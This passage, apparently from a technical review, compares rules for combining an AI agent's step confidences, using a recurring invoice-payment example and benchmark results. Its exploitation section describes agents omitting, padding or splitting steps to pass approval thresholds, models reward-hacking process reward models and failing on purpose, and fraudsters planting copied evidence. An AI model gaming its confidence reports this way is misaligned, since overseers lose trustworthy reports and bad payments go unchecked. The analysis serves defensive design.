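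A more direct approach is to recalibrate the combined confidence against the outcomes of whole tasks. This corrects for average dependence as well as overconfidence, and it needs no labels for individual steps. On the chained questions, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model whose inputs were the mean, minimum, maximum, product and number of the step confidences. Its ECE was 0.04 to 0.18, compared with 0.36 to 0.53 for the product alone. On HotpotQA, recalibrating the forecasts with 25 labelled trajectories improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and with 200 it almost always did. A company that recalibrates this way can start from any rule, so the choice between rules depends mostly on how well each separates successes from failures.

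## Which rule predicts success best: tests on reasoning models and agents

Several studies apply two or more rules to the same solutions or trajectories. Most test how well each rule ranks successes above failures. A few also test calibration, and in those studies the rule that ranks best is often not the best calibrated.

### Picking the best of several solutions

The first comparisons of these rules came from research on process reward models, which score each step of another model's reasoning. In the usual test, a language model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and the process reward model scores every step. A rule combines the step scores into one score per solution, and researchers count how often the top-scoring solution has the right answer. This tests only how the rule ranks solutions, because halving every solution's score would leave the same one on top.

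Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the product and the minimum in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) and found little difference. One very low step score makes both low. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 ranks below one with three scores of 0.90 under either rule. The minimums are 0.30 and 0.90, and the products are 0.29 and 0.73.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, added a third option, the score of the last step, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They argue that the best rule depends on what a step score means.

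Some process reward models learn from labels that people or a language model judge gave to individual steps. Their scores estimate the chance that *this step is correct*. Others learn from Monte Carlo labels. To label a step, a model completes the solution from that point eight times, and the label depends on how many attempts reach the right answer. The resulting scores are closer to the chance that *this solution will end correctly*.

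Scores of the second kind should not be multiplied. Let $V_k$ be the chance of a correct ending given the first $k$ steps. Each $V_k$ already takes account of every earlier step, so the last one, $V_n$, is the estimate to report. A product gives the same number only if its factors are the changes from one forecast to the next:

$$V_n = V_0 \times \frac{V_1}{V_0} \times \frac{V_2}{V_1} \times \dots \times \frac{V_n}{V_{n-1}}$$

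Suppose the invoice agent forecasts the chance of a correct payment after each of its four steps, and the forecasts are 0.70, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80. It should report the latest forecast, 0.80. Multiplying the forecasts gives 0.33, which counts the same doubts four times, and the minimum, 0.70, is the first forecast and is out of date.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks, with eight solutions per problem from either a small Qwen model (7 billion parameters) or a large one (72 billion). The table gives the average percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was right.

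| Scoring model | Labels | Small: last | Small: product | Small: minimum | Large: last | Large: product | Large: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
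| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge agree | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge agree | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

The bottom three rows mostly fit the argument, since the product and the minimum do at least as well as the last score in all but one comparison. The top four rows, which cover the models trained on Monte Carlo labels, fit it badly. Zhang and colleagues write that the last score is significantly better for these models, but in these averages it does best for only one of the four with the small solver and for none with the large one.

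Much of this comes from one benchmark, MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the large solver writing the solutions, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B chose correctly there 83.4% of the time using the product and 67.1% using the last score. Without MMLU STEM, the last score leads for three of the four Monte Carlo models with the small solver, though it leads clearly for only one with the large solver. On Chinese mathematics benchmarks, however, the last score was the worst choice for all four models with the small solver and for three of the four with the large one.

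The argument about meaning is sound, but these data support it only weakly. A likely reason is that real Monte Carlo scores are imperfect forecasts of success. Zhang and colleagues recommend counting a step as correct if any of the eight attempts succeeds. A step from which the solver succeeds only 25% of the time then gets a positive label 90% of the time, because all eight attempts fail with probability 0.75⁸, or 0.10. A model trained on such labels may still rank solutions well, but its last score can't be treated as a probability of success.

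The rules also overlap. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and three other models, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so the minimum and the last score were the same in those cases. The choice of rule mattered less than other choices. With the small solver, majority voting among the eight answers, which needs no step scores, was right 66.2% of the time, more often than any of the first five models in the table under any rule.

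A company that needs every field of an invoice to be right has another reason to be wary of these tests, which check only the final answer. A solution can reach a right answer through a wrong step. The Qwen team found that a model trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels was better than one trained on human labels at picking solutions (65.9% against 64.9%) but much worse at locating wrong steps, with an average F1 score of 40.1 against 56.5.

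A weakest-link rule can also work without marked steps. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), by Fu and colleagues, moves a window along a model's written reasoning, measures the model's confidence in the text inside it, and can score the solution by its least confident stretch. The system uses such scores to discard weak solutions or give them less weight in a vote, so it too is ranking solutions. It uses stretches because an average over thousands of words can hide a short lapse that ruins the answer. The minimum over single words would be too sensitive, since a model can be unsure of a word merely because several would fit.

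### Token probabilities in customer-service agents

The results for agents are less encouraging. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared rules on five language models and four sets of tasks that require tools. One set, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), has 200 tasks. The other three come from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline (50 tasks), a telecom company (114) or a shop (114).

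At every turn, the agent either calls a tool or writes to the customer. Bouchard and Chauhan calculated each action's confidence from its token probabilities, then combined the confidences across turns by taking the first, the average, the minimum or the last, but did not multiply them. The table gives AUROCs for one of their scores, the geometric mean of an action's token probabilities. The first four columns of figures are for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the last is the average over all five models and all four task sets.

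| Rule | BFCL | Airline | Telecom | Shop | All models and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Minimum | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Last | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With the same model and score, the minimum is the best of the four rules in the shop and by far the worst in telecom. Its AUROC of 0.24 in telecom means that a failed task got a *higher* score than a successful one about three times out of four. An overseer who checked the trajectories with the lowest minimum would have spent most of their effort on the wrong ones. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 12 telecom tasks, so the figure is rough, but its 95% interval lies well below 0.5.

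Such reversals also occur with rules other than the minimum. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, another score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns but 0.23 when taken from the first turn. Across three scores, four rules, five models and four task sets, 91 of 240 AUROCs fell below 0.5. A score with no information would fall below 0.5 about half the time. Only 21 of the 240 had intervals entirely below 0.5, and 15 of those were on telecom. Most of the scores with AUROCs below 0.5 are therefore better described as uninformative than as misleading.

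On the three customer-service sets, the best single combination of score and rule averaged an AUROC of 0.53. Using the outcomes to pick the best combination for each model and task set raised the average only to 0.62. A company would have to choose before seeing the outcomes, so it could not do even that well.

Some other sources of confidence predicted success better than token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the best method of each kind for every model and task set. The average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for asking the model to judge its finished transcript, and 0.71 for rerunning the task three times and comparing the agent's actions. Comparing only the final messages of the reruns did worst, at 0.60. Token probabilities had the most variants to choose from, so picking the best variant favored them.

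### Stated confidence in household and shopping tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* tests both ranking and calibration, using confidences that the agents state at each step. The tasks come from ALFWorld, the simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the results for the most basic agent, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting:

| Tasks | Measure | Last | Average | Minimum |
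|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | ECE | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| | Brier | 0.258 | 0.272 | 0.236 |
| | AUROC | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
| WebShop | ECE | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| | Brier | 0.288 | 0.305 | 0.298 |
| | AUROC | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 |

On ALFWorld, the minimum is the best calibrated of the three but the worst at ranking. The paper tests seven agent designs on both sets of tasks, which gives 14 comparisons. The minimum has the lowest ECE in nine of them. In all 14, the minimum has the lowest AUROC and the last confidence has the highest.

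The minimum's better ECE probably has little to do with weak links. These agents are overconfident, and the minimum can never be higher than the average or the last value, so it reduces overconfidence whether or not the lowest value belongs to the step that failed. The Brier scores support this reading. ReAct succeeded on 63.6% of ALFWorld tasks, so assigning every task a confidence of 0.636 would have given a Brier score of 0.232, slightly better than the minimum's 0.236. On WebShop, where ReAct succeeded on 29.3% of tasks, assigning every task a confidence of 0.293 would have given 0.207, far better than any of the three rules.

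A company with records of whether past tasks succeeded should therefore prefer the last confidence here, because recalibration could lower that score's ECE but could not fix the minimum's poor ranking of tasks. The choice is harder for a company without such records, because the minimum is less inflated but is a poor guide to which tasks to check.

The last confidence may do so well on these tasks because it partly reflects an outcome that the agent can already see. An ALFWorld agent that has just put the mug on the desk has good reason to be confident, and one that is still looking for the mug at the 50-step limit does not. The invoice's last step, the arithmetic, doesn't show whether the whole task worked. The last confidence is a sensible choice when it refers to the whole task, or when the last step reveals the outcome.

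### A product that mostly counts steps

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, adds the product to the comparison. The study is mainly about when an agent should ask its user for missing details, but it also tests how well confidence predicts failure, with five language models and 100 tasks per condition. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop it uses REAL, a benchmark of tasks on copies of 11 real websites. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 when it simply stated a confidence at each step:

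| Rule | WebShop AUROC | ALFWorld AUROC | REAL AUROC | WebShop ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.424 | 0.484 |
| Average | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.526 | 0.433 |
| Minimum | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.564 | 0.236 |
| Product | 0.781 | 0.909 | 0.503 | 0.171 |

On WebShop, the last confidence again ranks best but has the worst ECE. On ALFWorld, the product ranks best, and on REAL, no rule is much better than guessing.

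What Matsnev calls the "product" is a geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product of $T$ confidences. This corrects for the number of steps. Ten steps at 0.9 have a product of 0.35 but a geometric mean of 0.9, the same as one step at 0.9. The geometric mean is a kind of average and doesn't estimate the chance that every step succeeds.

However, the published numbers look like those of a plain product. Stated confidences tend to be close together, so their geometric mean and ordinary average should be nearly equal and rank tasks in nearly the same way. But on ALFWorld, the geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.909 and the ordinary average had an AUROC of 0.645.

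Matsnev probably tested the ordinary product rule, despite the formula, and a check in the same paper also supports this. Matsnev replaced every stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 1 and applied the "product" again. The geometric mean of such numbers is about 0.39 for ten steps and 0.37 for fifty, so it would be almost unrelated to length or success. Yet on ALFWorld the random numbers had an AUROC of 0.916. Their ECE was 0.565 when 57.5% of tasks succeeded, which implies scores of around 0.01. That is far too low for a geometric mean but expected for a plain product of many random numbers.

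The product of random numbers carried no information about the agent's confidence, only about how many steps it took, yet it ranked ALFWorld tasks slightly better than the product of the real confidences did (0.916 against 0.909). The score 1/length, which uses only the number of steps, did better still, at 0.957. Failed attempts in ALFWorld run longer, so the product, like any score that shrinks with each step, will look like a good predictor of failure. On WebShop, the real confidences did better, with an AUROC of 0.781 against 0.712 for random numbers and 0.735 for 1/length, but with 100 tasks a gap of that size could be chance.

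Conversation length may also partly explain why the minimum ranked customer-service outcomes well in the shop but backwards in telecom. The minimum tends to fall as a conversation gets longer, because each turn is another chance for a low value. In the shop, GPT-4o mini's successful conversations averaged 11.1 turns and its failures 15.7. In telecom, successes averaged 16.1 turns and failures 14.1. Token confidence must have contributed too, because the number of turns alone had an AUROC of 0.40 in telecom, which is not as low as the minimum's 0.24.

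In Bouchard and Chauhan, preferring shorter conversations gives an average AUROC of 0.66 across the 15 combinations of model and customer-service task set. The best fixed rule for combining token probabilities averages 0.53, and choosing the rule with hindsight raises this only to 0.62. Any report that a rule predicts failure should therefore include the step count's AUROC for comparison.

Length can be a good warning sign for an overseer, but a product of step confidences that predicts failure only by reflecting the number of steps will fail where that number doesn't vary. Every invoice in the accounts department goes through the same four steps, so the product's success on ALFWorld and the minimum's failure on telecom are not evidence of how well either rule would pick out the bad invoices.

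### Learning the combination from past trajectories

With labelled trajectories, a developer doesn't have to choose a rule in advance. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration reduces each trajectory to 48 numbers and fits a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of success. The 48 numbers fall into four groups:

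- how token confidence changes from step to step;
- how stable it is within a step;
- its values at the first and last steps;
- the number and length of the steps.

The averages and minimums of the simple rules are among the statistics that go into such a model, and the data decide how much each one counts. One version keeps all 48 features, while a reduced version drops those that contribute little. The reduced version did best in the paper's main comparison, where the alternative was the average token probability of the last step, with or without temperature scaling (a one-parameter correction that makes confidences more or less extreme):

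| Questions | Measure | Last step | Last step, rescaled | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | ECE | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| | Brier | 0.186 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| | AUROC | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | ECE | 0.424 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| | Brier | 0.413 | 0.258 | 0.213 |
| | AUROC | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | ECE | 0.686 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
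| | Brier | 0.561 | 0.278 | 0.090 |
| | AUROC | 0.604 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The most striking result, a drop in ECE from 0.686 to 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam, is probably the least meaningful. The ECEs and Brier scores together suggest that the agent answered only about 10% of these questions correctly. If so, a constant forecast of 10% would have had a Brier score of about 0.09 and an ECE near zero, so the learned model was hardly better than a constant. Temperature scaling performed so poorly because it can lower an overconfident score towards 0.5 but not below it. A correction that could also shift the scores would have been a fairer baseline. The gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are more convincing because AUROC also rose, by 0.05 and 0.09 respectively.

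The weights differ between tasks, which is consistent with no simple rule performing best on every task. On GPQA, the model relied mostly on the first and last steps. On SimpleQA, it spread its weight more evenly over changes between steps, stability within steps, and position. Across the study's eight benchmarks, the most important feature most often came from the start or end of the trajectory.

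A learned combination can also be badly calibrated on new tasks. Weights learned on SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA than weights learned on HotpotQA itself, with ECEs of 0.070 and 0.082. But weights learned on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Their AUROC there was 0.645, the same as for weights learned on the exam itself, so they ranked the answers equally well. Only their estimate of how often the agent succeeds was wrong, and a modest number of labelled cases from the new task would probably correct it.

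Results were similarly mixed when a model was trained on seven benchmarks together and tested on an eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tools. This pooled model had a better ECE than one trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). This suggests that a company with a few hundred labelled invoices would do better to train on its own records when deciding which invoices to check. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, whereas Lin and colleagues' simpler model needs only the stated confidences.

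### Modelling how uncertainty spreads

Two other methods try to describe how doubt at one step affects the rest of the trajectory. SAUP, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, gives each step an uncertainty $U_n$ and a weight $W_n$ that depends on the agent's situation, for example on how far it has drifted from the question. It then takes the root mean square over all $N$ steps:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(W_n U_n)^2}$$

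Squaring gives large doubts more influence than an average would. The invoice's doubts of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.01 average 0.09, and their root mean square with equal weights is 0.115. A weakest-link rule would give 0.20, the largest doubt, so the root mean square lies between the two. It is a score for ranking rather than the probability that at least one required step fails, which can't be lower than the largest doubt.

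Matsnev cites an AUROC improvement of up to 20% for SAUP over methods that use only the final step. Bouchard and Chauhan built five imitations of SAUP for their customer-service agents. The imitations had average AUROCs between 0.426 and 0.434, worse than guessing and well below the best simple rule's 0.53. The most elaborate one, which inferred the agent's situation with a statistical model, beat equal weights in only seven of 15 cases. SAUP itself uses the agent's written reasoning and, in its learned version, labels for the agent's situation. The customer-service records had neither, so the result mainly shows that SAUP's weighting is hard to reproduce without that information.

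*UProp* splits each decision's uncertainty into a new part and a part inherited from earlier decisions. It estimates the inherited part by how much more likely the earlier decisions make the current one. The method needs several sampled trajectories for every task, which may be feasible for answering questions but not for irreversible actions such as payments. Neither Matsnev nor Bouchard and Chauhan tested *UProp* against the minimum or the product.

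### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies compares the minimum, the product, Dempster–Shafer combination and Bayesian updating on the same agent trajectories. Matsnev comes closest, comparing the minimum with the product. The audit-risk study compares Dempster's rule only with an average. The main results for Holistic Trajectory Calibration include neither the minimum nor the product, so it is unclear how much of the method's advantage comes from learning the weights and how much from using more than the last step.

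The benchmarks also don't separate required steps from corroborating checks, which is the distinction that matters most for choosing a rule. An agent's turns in a customer-service conversation include both, along with retries and small talk, and all the rules treat them alike. A test suited to the invoice example would use cases with a fixed set of required fields, several sources for some of those fields, and a label for each field as well as for the payment. Dempster's rule or Bayesian updating would first combine the sources within each field, and the minimum or the product would then combine the fields.

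Each rule should also be recalibrated the same way on one half of the cases and tested on the other half. Otherwise a rule can win on ECE just by giving lower numbers for an overconfident agent, as the minimum seems to have done on ALFWorld. After recalibration, the Brier score would show whether a rule predicts success better than the base rate, and a comparison with the step count would show whether the improvement came from the confidences.

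Such a test would need more cases than most of these studies had. In Bouchard and Chauhan's results, a typical AUROC was uncertain by about ±0.10, even with at least 20 successes and 20 failures. Halving that uncertainty takes about four times as many tasks, so their larger task sets would need to grow to roughly 450 to 800 tasks. An accounts department that records which payments turned out to be wrong could collect that many invoices in a few days, but the sample would need to include enough wrong payments to learn anything about them.

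## How each rule can be exploited

Matsnev tested agents that had nothing to gain from a high confidence score, and so did Bouchard and Chauhan. In an accounts department, though, an agent might be rewarded for paying invoices without human help, and a fraudster might want a false invoice approved. A rule that works well on ordinary cases can fail once somebody has a reason to exploit it.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

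One way to test a set of probabilities is to treat them as prices. If an agent gives a claim a confidence of 0.80, it should be willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.80. A Dutch book is a set of trades at the agent's own prices that makes it lose money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a Dutch book exists whenever the prices break the laws of probability. Prices that allow no Dutch book are called coherent.

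Suppose claims A and B each have a confidence of 0.5. Exactly one of four combinations must be true: both claims, only A, only B, or neither. An agent trades one ticket for each combination, which pays 1 if that combination is true, and uses its confidence as the price. The minimum rule gives each combination 0.5, so the agent would buy all four tickets for 2 and get back only 1. The product rule gives each combination 0.25, so the four tickets cost 1 in total and the agent has no certain loss. The sum of doubts gives each combination 0, so the agent would give all four tickets away and then owe 1.

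Under the minimum rule, the tickets' total cost exceeds 1 by less when the steps are reliable. For two steps that are each more likely right than wrong, the four tickets cost 1 plus twice the smaller doubt, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. For the invoice's amount (0.95) and contract terms (0.80), the smaller doubt is 0.05, so the tickets cost 1.10. For all four invoice steps, the tickets for the 16 combinations of right and wrong cost 1.48.

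A single minimum can be coherent. The invoice's minimum of 0.80 is the exact chance of a correct payment if all other faults occur only on invoices that also have the wrong terms. But "wrong supplier, right terms" must then have a probability of 0, and the minimum rule gives it 0.10. A company that needs only one number per invoice therefore avoids the problem, but one that uses the rule to set aside money for each way a payment can go wrong will set aside too much.

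Dempster–Shafer beliefs in a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1. If a tool puts 0.8 on "genuine" and 0.2 on "don't know", the beliefs in "genuine" and "not genuine" are 0.8 and 0. An agent that sold a ticket on each outcome at those prices, with the winning ticket paying 1, would collect 0.8 and owe 1. It avoids a Dutch book if it buys tickets at the belief and sells them only at the plausibility.

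A coherent number can still be inaccurate. The product rule is coherent even when steps tend to fail together, which makes its independence assumption false. A bettor who knew about the dependence could profit on average, though not with certainty.

### Agents whose parts answer separately

Totals above 1 also occur without the minimum rule. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, studies agents that send related questions to separate models. In one example, four models each estimate the chance that a different sector (infrastructure, model labs, applications or "other") will produce the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026. Exactly one sector must win, but each model sees only its own, and the four probabilities add up to 2.50.

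The main experiment simulated 1,876 cases. Kotawala randomly assigned each question in a group to one of four mid-range models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model's answers to the whole group were already coherent, so any incoherence came from mixing models.

| Questions in the group | Incoherent cases |
|---|---|
| Several outcomes, exactly one of which happens | 94% |
| A claim and its opposite | 66% |
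| Two claims, and whether at least one is true | 43% |
| Two claims, and whether both are true | 33% |

The minimum rule would have prevented the failures in the last row. If the agent had used the lower of the two claims' probabilities as the probability that both were true, instead of asking another model, the three numbers would always have been coherent.

These percentages count any incoherence, however small. Kotawala measures its size by the distance to the nearest coherent set of numbers. For mutually exclusive outcomes, this is usually the total's excess over 1 divided by the square root of the number of outcomes, so the four sectors have a distance of 0.75. On such groups, a panel of stronger models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was incoherent in 97.8% of cases. But its average distance was 0.072, compared with 0.118 for the mid-range panel, and only 43% of its cases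 had a distance above 0.05, or an excess of 0.10 for four outcomes.

Kotawala tried several remedies on groups with exactly one winner:

| Remedy | Average distance | Still above 0.05 | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 86% | |
| Give each model search results | 0.283 | 87% | 67% |
| Tell each model about the other outcomes | 0.066 | 53% | 17% |
| Have another language model reconcile the answers | 0.028 | 15% | 7% |
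| Calculate the nearest coherent numbers | 0 | 0% | 0% |

(The first two remedies used only 30 groups, where the average distance without a remedy was 0.260.)

The calculation usually subtracts the same amount from every probability (0.375 for each of the four sectors). It was certain to win this comparison because Kotawala gave it the exact constraint, while the language models had to work from a description. A capable agent can also avoid the problem if it sees the whole question. In another test, a strong reasoning model that could consult the specialists repeatedly before answering had no incoherent results in 200 trials, though it made almost seven calls per outcome.

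The financial harm depends on how a bettor uses the probabilities. On 1,770 bets with known outcomes, the repair raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, equivalent to about 12% more money per bet. The gain was only 0.006 for betting strategies that corrected the incoherence themselves. Kotawala also warns that repaired probabilities can still be confidently wrong.

### Hiding, adding and splitting steps

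An agent rewarded for high confidence can raise its score by changing which steps it reports. In each row below, the work and the true chance of a correct payment are the same:

| Steps reported | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Contract terms left out | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A trivial fifth step added at 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Contract terms split into two steps at 0.894 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

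Leaving out the weakest step raises all three numbers. Under the product rule, the invoice now passes the company's threshold of 0.75, so the company pays it without anyone considering the contract. The result of the sum-of-doubts rule rises from 0.64 to 0.84 and is no longer a safe lower bound.

Adding a trivial step, such as "opened the file", raises the average, slightly lowers the product, and doesn't change the minimum. Adding ten such steps raises the average to 0.97.

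Splitting a step is a subtler way to raise the minimum. The agent could divide the contract terms into "the contract covers this service" and "the contract allows this rate", with a confidence of 0.894 in the first and 0.894 in the second assuming the first is right. The agent can report both numbers honestly, since they multiply to the original 0.80. The product therefore stays the same, but the minimum rises to 0.894.

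The company can prevent much of this by setting the list of required steps itself and treating a missing step as unknown. Under Dempster–Shafer theory, an invoice with no evidence about its contract terms has a belief of 0 and would go to a person. A Bayesian system would use the share of past charges that their contracts allowed. With the minimum or the product, the developer has to add a rule for missing steps, such as scoring them as 0. A fixed list still doesn't stop an agent from exaggerating its confidence in each step.

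### What models learned from step scores

Models can learn these tricks without anyone intending it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, with a process reward model scoring each step of a solution. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

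The model had learned to write "thinking" steps without solving the problem. Summing the step scores encouraged this, because thinking steps tended to score well while attempted calculations risked negative scores. In one answer to a trigonometry problem, the model wrote seven steps that named useful identities but never put in a number.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a close approximation to the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as credit, and later steps get none, so adding high-scoring steps no longer helps. Training was stable for more than 200 updates, and average accuracy reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for verified correct answers.

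Around update 270, however, the model began to exploit the reward in another way, by giving empty answers or writing only "Thank you." Its accuracy fell sharply while its reward from step scores rose. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored these answers highly without any information that no solution would follow. This is the extreme case of omission, and taking the minimum can't prevent it because an answer with no mathematics contains no bad mathematical step.

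Another failure came from the baseline that each answer was compared with during training. One version penalised answers with more steps, so the model stopped using the blank lines that separated steps and wrote its whole solution as one step. A different baseline fixed this.

Verified answers to a tenth of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for a related model, training collapsed at update 365. The model had started producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct.

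A model can raise an average by padding its solution with trivial correct steps. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps marked correct, and models responded by breaking simple operations into many small steps. If one of four steps is wrong, the share is 0.75, but adding 16 trivial correct steps raises it to 0.95. Under another reward, which divided each step's credit by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step.

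The minimum doesn't always help in training. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a much smaller model on one combined score given at the end of each solution. Using the average or the minimum lowered accuracy, and the maximum did best on school mathematics. Cheng and colleagues' later success with the minimum may therefore be due as much to how they distributed credit among the steps as to the minimum itself.

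### Rewarding an accurate final number

The company could instead reward the agent for a final confidence that matches outcomes. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the agent gets its best expected score only by reporting its true belief. The Brier score has this property. If the payment has a chance $p$ of being right and the agent reports $q$, the expected penalty is:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

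The agent's report affects only the last term, which is 0 when $q = p$. If the agent hides the contract step and reports 0.85 instead of 0.68, its expected penalty rises by about 0.03. Under this penalty, the agent gains nothing by hiding, padding or splitting steps, whichever combination rule it uses.

Other rewards can outweigh this penalty. Raising the invoice's confidence from 0.677 to the threshold of 0.75 adds only 0.005 to the expected penalty, so a small bonus for each automatic payment makes the exaggeration worthwhile. The company also has to discover its wrong payments, since any it misses will count as successes.

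A proper score can also reward deliberate failure, the loophole that Xuan and colleagues designed one of their rewards to close. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, measured how much damage it can do. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the source passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training:

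| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| The same, minus the Brier penalty | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| The same, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The weight on the penalty explains the difference between the middle two rows. With a weight of $k$, a model that has a chance $p$ of answering correctly, and reports $p$ as its confidence, has an expected reward of $p - kp(1-p)$. When $k = 1$, this equals $p^2$, so trying is never worse than failing on purpose, which earns 0. When $k = 2$, it equals $p(2p-1)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 0.5. The model then earns more by giving up on hard questions, and it sometimes did so by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

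This might be tolerable for an invoice agent, because the invoice would go to a person. But the company would lose many correct answers and might not notice the problem in testing. With twice the Brier penalty, accuracy was almost normal on one set of mathematics problems but fell to nearly zero on another.

Tan and colleagues give three conditions for a safe reward. Higher confidence must raise the reward for correct answers and lower it for wrong ones, reporting confidence honestly must give the highest expected reward, and that expected reward must increase with the chance of being right.

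The version with $k = 1$ comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, the model's ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). The improvement carried over only partly to six other datasets, where the average ECE was 0.21 against 0.46. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers could also add up to more than 1, which would allow a Dutch book. The training scored one answer at a time and did not constrain the total.

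### Copied and planted evidence

Outsiders can exploit a rule by supplying false evidence. Suppose five web pages list a supplier as genuine, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. A Bayesian system that starts from even odds and treats the pages as independent reaches odds of 32 to 1, a probability of 0.97. If a fraudster copied one page five times, the correct probability is at most 0.67. The weakest-link rule, which takes the minimum, gives 0.67 however many copies there are.

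The minimum is much more vulnerable than the Bayesian rule to a planted low score. If the five pages are honest and independent, and a competitor plants a sixth that gives a probability of 0.05, the minimum falls to 0.05. The Bayesian figure falls only to 0.63, because the other five pages still count. Dempster's rule is vulnerable to both attacks because it counts copies as new evidence, and a single source can rule out an answer by giving it no mass, as in Zadeh's example.

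An attacker would plant copies to get a fraudulent payment approved, or doubts to hold up a supplier's payments. A wrongly blocked invoice is usually less harmful than a wrongly approved one because a person can still release it, but an attacker who can block hundreds could overwhelm the reviewers.

Tempering with a fixed power gives limited protection, because a fraudster can add more copies. It is safer to group pages by origin and count each origin once, or to limit how far all unvetted pages together can move the odds. If their combined ratio is capped at 4, for example, no number of pages can raise a probability of 0.50 above 0.80.

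The likelihood ratio should also account for fraudsters planting pages. Suppose supporting pages exist for 80% of genuine suppliers and 40% of fraudulent ones, so the ratio is 2. If half of the fraudsters then start planting a page, supporting pages will exist for 70% of fraudulent suppliers, and the ratio will fall to 1.14. A company still using a ratio measured before fraudsters learned of the check would give these pages too much weight.

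The company can protect the minimum from planted doubts by restricting which sources may supply a required step's confidence. An outside web page would then be combined with other evidence about the supplier and could not set the score for the whole payment.

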